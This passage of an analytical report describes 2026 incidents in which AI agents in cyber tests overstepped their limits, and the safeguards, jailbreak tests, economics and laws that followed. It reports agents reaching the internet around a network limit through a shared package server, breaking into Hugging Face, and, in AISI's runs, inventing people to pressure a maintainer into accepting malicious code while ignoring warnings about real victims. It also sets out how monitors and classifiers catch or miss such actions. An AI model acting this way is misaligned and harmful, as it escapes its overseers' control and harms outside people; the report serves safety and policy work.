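The agents took control of that server in late June. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the server failed on July 4, investigators found the intrusion, rebuilt the server and closed the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again early the next day.

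From July 11 to 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of the server programs that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20, after an alert about other activity. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier.

The network limit stopped some attempts. On July 9, OpenAI's controls refused one agent a connection to the internet, but the agent then reached it through the package server. The limit failed because agents could still use this shared server, which had its own outside connection.

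OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitor can't restrain an agent if the people who receive its alerts let the agent continue working.

#### AISI's 122 runs

AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

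In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. OpenAI says Sol's actions involved real outside accounts and services, and the attack it prepared didn't work. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

AISI's sandbox was on, and no agent tried to break out of it. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, but it couldn't protect anyone on the internet, which AISI let the agents use to download tools. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

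#### Anthropic's models at an outside tester

Anthropic reports four incidents in tests built by one outside company. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies the company as Irregular, which also tested models for OpenAI and Meta. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the company unintentionally left internet access open and that some models then took offensive action in the real world.

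Claude's mistaken belief that everything was simulated may explain some of this behavior, but probably not all of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also covers the AISI incident, blames poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### What changed, and at what cost

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that AISI has tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design. AISI could then resume most of its work, about two months after the incident. Staff must now justify any internet access they give an agent, and AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

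Checking for impossible tasks is a low-cost safeguard with no equivalent among misuse filters. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were never solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them work longer. But removing impossible tasks wouldn't be enough, because some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions to solve the task properly.

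Anthropic added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test or use unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Anthropic also began blocking outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters and reduced the number of people and programs with access to model weights. The classifier may use little computing, but the wider response was expensive. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

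OpenAI made larger changes. It put risky code in stronger sandboxes, added a separate layer of network controls around them, and expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August OpenAI was testing more slowly, had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and had paused work on Astra until it could move that work to more secure systems.

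On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction, even though the company had recently had strong reasons to improve its limits. A single inexpensive limit is therefore not enough. A developer also needs a way to notice when a limit fails and stop the agent.

Monitoring does restrain AI agents that exceed their instructions, but it takes significant computing power. OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing, about 20 times the overhead of Anthropic's newest filter. The monitors have far more to process than a short request and answer because they examine the agent's reasoning, its commands and how its actions fit together.

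A cascade could reduce the cost. Anthropic used one to search old transcripts for further incidents. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But a first stage looking only for internet access would miss an agent that attacks the developer's own systems.

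### Have the safeguards had a measurable effect?

The largest reported effect comes from a nearly free change, which is to run the model with the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this change could cut the rate to less than 1% of its earlier level. The experiments changed the instructions and the software together, so they don't show how much the instructions achieved alone.

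Instructions may work less well on other models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes later reviews of the AISI incident. AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, and the model often acknowledged the possible harm but continued. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This gap suggests that the choice of model can matter as much as the limits around it.

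OpenAI also ran some of its product safeguards on records of the July incident. A second model that reviews risky commands would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This is encouraging because an attack takes many steps, and stopping an early one can prevent the rest. But OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for this test, so it's unclear how often the reviewer would interrupt legitimate work.

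OpenAI's finding that its cyber filters would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers is much weaker evidence. The task was to write exploits, so the filters would probably have flagged agents that followed their instructions too. The finding doesn't show that a filter can recognize when an agent exceeds its instructions.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so it could take an hour to pause an agent. That would have been fast enough in July, since the agents had internet access for about three days before the break-in. It could be too slow for an agent that does its damage with one command. Anthropic's method has an advantage in that case because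 it blocks the action first.

This estimate also relies on hindsight, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what the agents had done. It also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, though they didn't act on one in June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13, which excludes both the June alert and OpenAI's response after July 19.

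AISI could get better evidence by repeating its July test with the new controls on. If the controls had no effect and Mythos 5 again overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, the chance of seeing no unsanctioned action in 20 independent runs would be only about 1%. AISI would have to count blocked attempts separately, because a network limit can prevent harm without making agents less likely to attempt unsanctioned actions.

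## If the safeguards are cheap, why does not every developer use them?

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls on agents after serious incidents of their own. Nearly every company with a published safety policy promises some protection against misuse, but some other developers lack filters that work against even common attacks.

### What developers promise and what they run

By December 2025, twenty companies had agreed to publish safety policies for their most capable models and twelve had done so, according to METR. All twelve policies include safeguards against misuse, and all except the one from Naver, a South Korean company, include weight security. Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among the twelve.

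The table sets some of these promises beside the results of FAR.AI's July 2026 test:

| Developer | Promise on misuse, December 2025 | Universal jailbreaks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several layers, red-teaming, quick repairs, monitoring | None found |
| OpenAI | Safeguards for each route to severe harm, with a target for how well each must work | None found |
| Google DeepMind | A reviewed safety case before release, with measures chosen for each risk | Found in every field except biology |
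| xAI | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and ordinary refusals for cyber | Found in every field except biology |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No policy on METR's list | Not tested |

The wording of a policy seems to be a poor guide to how well the safeguards work. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, criticized Anthropic's policy for describing high-level outcomes without measurable procedures, and OpenAI's for giving only illustrative examples of safeguards. Yet these two companies' models withstood FAR.AI's attacks. (Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.)

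xAI's policy contains an actual number, but the criterion as METR quotes it doesn't mention jailbreaks. A model could meet it on plain questions and still answer most of them under a jailbreak. For cyber attacks, xAI relied on basic refusals because outside assessments had placed its models below a human professional. Cyber later turned out to be the cheapest field in which to break Grok 4.5, though xAI may have changed its approach by then.

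Google is a harder case to explain, since it helped develop cheap probes and runs them in versions of Gemini. A company can have the right tools and still leave gaps in what they cover. In *AI #190*, thezvi called the safety report for Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon robust, but had not yet reviewed it in detail. iAfrica reports that Argon also did best in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, with a 2.3% failure rate within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. But these tests measure whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, so they don't show how it responds to a user who asks for help making a weapon.

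FAR.AI's methods show how uneven protection is across models. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro to draft their harmful test questions, then had open-weight models rate the questions because closed models often refused.

Promises on weight security vary too. Microsoft says it will protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and expects models at its highest risk level to need physical limits on bandwidth, a form of egress limit. xAI claims it can already stop a motivated thief who isn't backed by a state. Nvidia promises to restrict access to a model's weights "initially" when the model shows frontier capabilities before release.

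### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

The Minimal Standard that FAR.AI published with its leaderboard leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. Version 1.0 lists 67 techniques that a model should withstand, in four groups:

- 23 ways of presenting a harmful request
- 21 additions meant to make the model more likely to comply
- 17 changes to the form of the request
- 6 follow-up messages

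To meet the standard, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably produces usable help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyber attacks. FAR.AI plans for later versions to include attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

Timm and colleagues also give five recommendations for reaching the standard at low cost. The cost figures come from the tests and company reports described earlier:

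| Recommendation | What the developer does | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reasoning | Checks the model's hidden reasoning and plans for tool use | About 20% extra computing for OpenAI's broader monitoring of agents |
| Monitor internal signals | Runs probes on the activations | Almost none per request |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Checks text, encoded text and text in images, with the conversation so far | About 1% for Anthropic's newest filter, including its probe |
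| Strengthen the order of instructions | Trains the model not to let users override the developer's safety rules | Training only |
| Test combined attacks | Turns each jailbreak it finds into a reusable test | $3,700 to $5,000 in requests for 1,000 random attacks on Grok or Gemini |

Monitoring the model's reasoning may help catch disguised answers. A user can ask the model to encode its answer, but its hidden reasoning doesn't have to follow the user's style instructions, so it may stay readable. Timm and colleagues warn against relying on text filters alone, since attackers can often get past them with indirect wording.

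*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as built entirely from defenses that other developers already run. According to the technical report, the recommendations also draw on FAR.AI's own red-teaming. Either way, the standard shows how far a company's defenses lag behind those of the best-defended models.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave results consistent with the standard, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of it. FAR.AI tested no other companies' models, so the results don't show whether Meta's or Mistral's would pass.

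FAR.AI sent its findings to all four companies before publication, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied publicly that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. His objection is fair, since FAR.AI didn't measure how much the answers would help an attacker, but it doesn't explain why the same attacks failed on two competitors' models. Anthropic attributed its results to sustained investment in its safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, didn't respond to a reporter's request for comment.

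### The developer pays and others benefit

Companies rarely explain why they left out a safeguard, so the reasons have to be inferred. Economics offers an obvious one. The developer pays for the filter, but most of the people it protects are not customers. If *C* is the yearly cost of a filter, *B* the expected harm it prevents, and *s* the share of that harm the developer would have borne itself, the filter pays for the developer only if

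*s* × *B* > *C*

As a made-up example, suppose a company spends $1 billion a year running its models and a filter adds 1% to that, or $10 million. If the filter lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by half a percentage point, it prevents $50 million of expected harm, five times what it costs. But if the company would bear a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, the filter saves it only $5 million a year, which is less than the company spends on it.

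At the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 filter, the cost would have been $237 million, more than the whole benefit in this example. The fall in cost makes a strong case for the filter from society's point of view, but the developer would save money by using it only if the developer had to pay for more than a fifth of the harm.

Government action can raise that share. But the US government intervened over Claude Fable 5, one of the best-defended models, so companies may conclude that better filters won't prevent government intervention.

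### Customers and attackers can go elsewhere

A company with a strict filter may also lose honest customers to a competitor. This worry is reasonable for cyber requests, because security professionals pay for heavy use and are often refused. The same can happen in safety research, as it did when FAR.AI switched to open-weight raters.

For chemical and biological weapons, the measured effects of filters support the worry much less. Anthropic's newest filter would refuse about one request in 2,000, and few businesses depend on the topics it blocks. Verified access can win back some of the customers the filter affects, but the developer then has to pay people to check applications.

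Attackers can also switch to a competitor's model, which gives developers an excuse to wait. If five companies offer equally capable models and only one has no filter, each of the other four could argue that its own filter is pointless until everyone has one. The fifth company can't argue this, because adding a filter would close the last gap and do the most good. Filters at only some companies still have some value, because switching takes attackers time.

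### Small companies have fewer people

Computing costs grow with the size of a service, but even a small company needs some red-teamers and engineers. If a basic safeguards team costs $5 million a year, that would be 0.5% of the budget for a company that spends $1 billion running its models, and 25% for one that spends $20 million. The best safeguards FAR.AI tested also took more than a year of repeated testing and repair, during which a startup might run out of money.

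Still, a small company doesn't have to repeat all that work. Anthropic has published its method for generating training examples, and testing with a basic round of automated attacks costs a few thousand dollars. If the company bought tests and a ready-made filter, its protection probably wouldn't match that of the leading companies, but it might stop the most common attacks. A shortage of staff or money is also a poor explanation for gaps at Google or xAI.

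### Does the model add any danger?

If a model gives attackers no uplift, a filter on it prevents no harm. This argument is sound in principle, and several policies include it, but it is hard to decide what to compare the model with when measuring uplift.

In the definitions METR quotes, OpenAI compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research or existing tools. If those tools include other companies' latest models, Amazon's comparison has the weakness that Özcan and colleagues saw in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. Under such a comparison, a dozen companies could each release a model that helps attackers and correctly claim that it added little to what was already available.

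Comparing a model with current tools is still the right way to estimate what one filter would prevent today, but a fixed baseline is better for deciding when the whole industry needs filters. It has also become harder to argue that a model adds no uplift for cyber attacks, given what GLM-5.3 and other recent models can do. Good safeguards take more than a year to develop, so a company that waits for clear proof of danger will probably have them too late.

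### Openness as a reason

Developers who publish weights can give a different reason for not requiring filters. Published weights let a hospital keep patient data on its own machines, researchers study how a model works, and a country avoid depending on a foreign company that might cut off its access. Even a cheap filter, if compulsory, would take away some of the control that users get from having their own copy.

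This is a serious argument for open weights, but a developer that releases them should still use the safeguards that are compatible with open release. It can filter its own hosted service. It can also remove some dangerous biology from the training data, which took less than 1% of the training computing in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. For cyber skills, no method that takes so little computing seems to exist, so the developer has to weigh the benefits of openness against releasing abilities that it can't take back.

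### What the law requires

None of the four main laws and codes appears to require a particular filter. They differ in what they ask developers to write down and who checks it:

| Measure | Main demand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Measurable risk levels, and security good enough to keep the risk acceptable | Voluntary code that supports duties under the AI Act, with fines possible since August 2026 |
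| California's SB 53 | A published safety policy that the developer must follow | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | An outside audit of safety practices | Audits not yet required as of July 2026 |

The EU code goes furthest on weight security. Companies that sign it commit to protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorized release throughout the model's life. The commitment doesn't specify a RAND security level, so a company and a regulator could disagree about what protection is adequate.

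California requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety policy. The policy has to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but each developer chooses its own measures. A company that promises a specific safeguard can break the law by dropping it. If xAI's limit of 1 in 20 is still in its policy, for example, California could hold the company to it. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, such as a list of measures the company "may" use, which commits it to very little.

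*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to examine what twelve frameworks commit companies to do. These commitments matter more now that legislators base reporting duties on the frameworks. California's penalties are modest, at no more than $1 million per violation, which is a tenth of the filter's yearly cost in the earlier example.

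The RAISE Act can't have been enforced yet. It is unclear whether California or the European Commission has penalized any company over a missing filter or poorly protected weights.

The Illinois audit could catch a company that doesn't run the safeguards it describes. Judging whether those safeguards are strong enough is harder. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research group GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to measure or compare protection against biological misuse.

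In late 2026, national governments were still deciding what to require of developers. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* reports that the US Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider legislation. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. The AI minister told developers not to release systems they can't adequately control, but the announcement does not require them to run filters.

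Governments could act sooner as customers. FAR.AI suggests making its Minimal Standard a condition of public contracts. That might persuade a large developer that sells to governments to meet the standard, but it would have little effect on one that publishes its weights for anyone to download.
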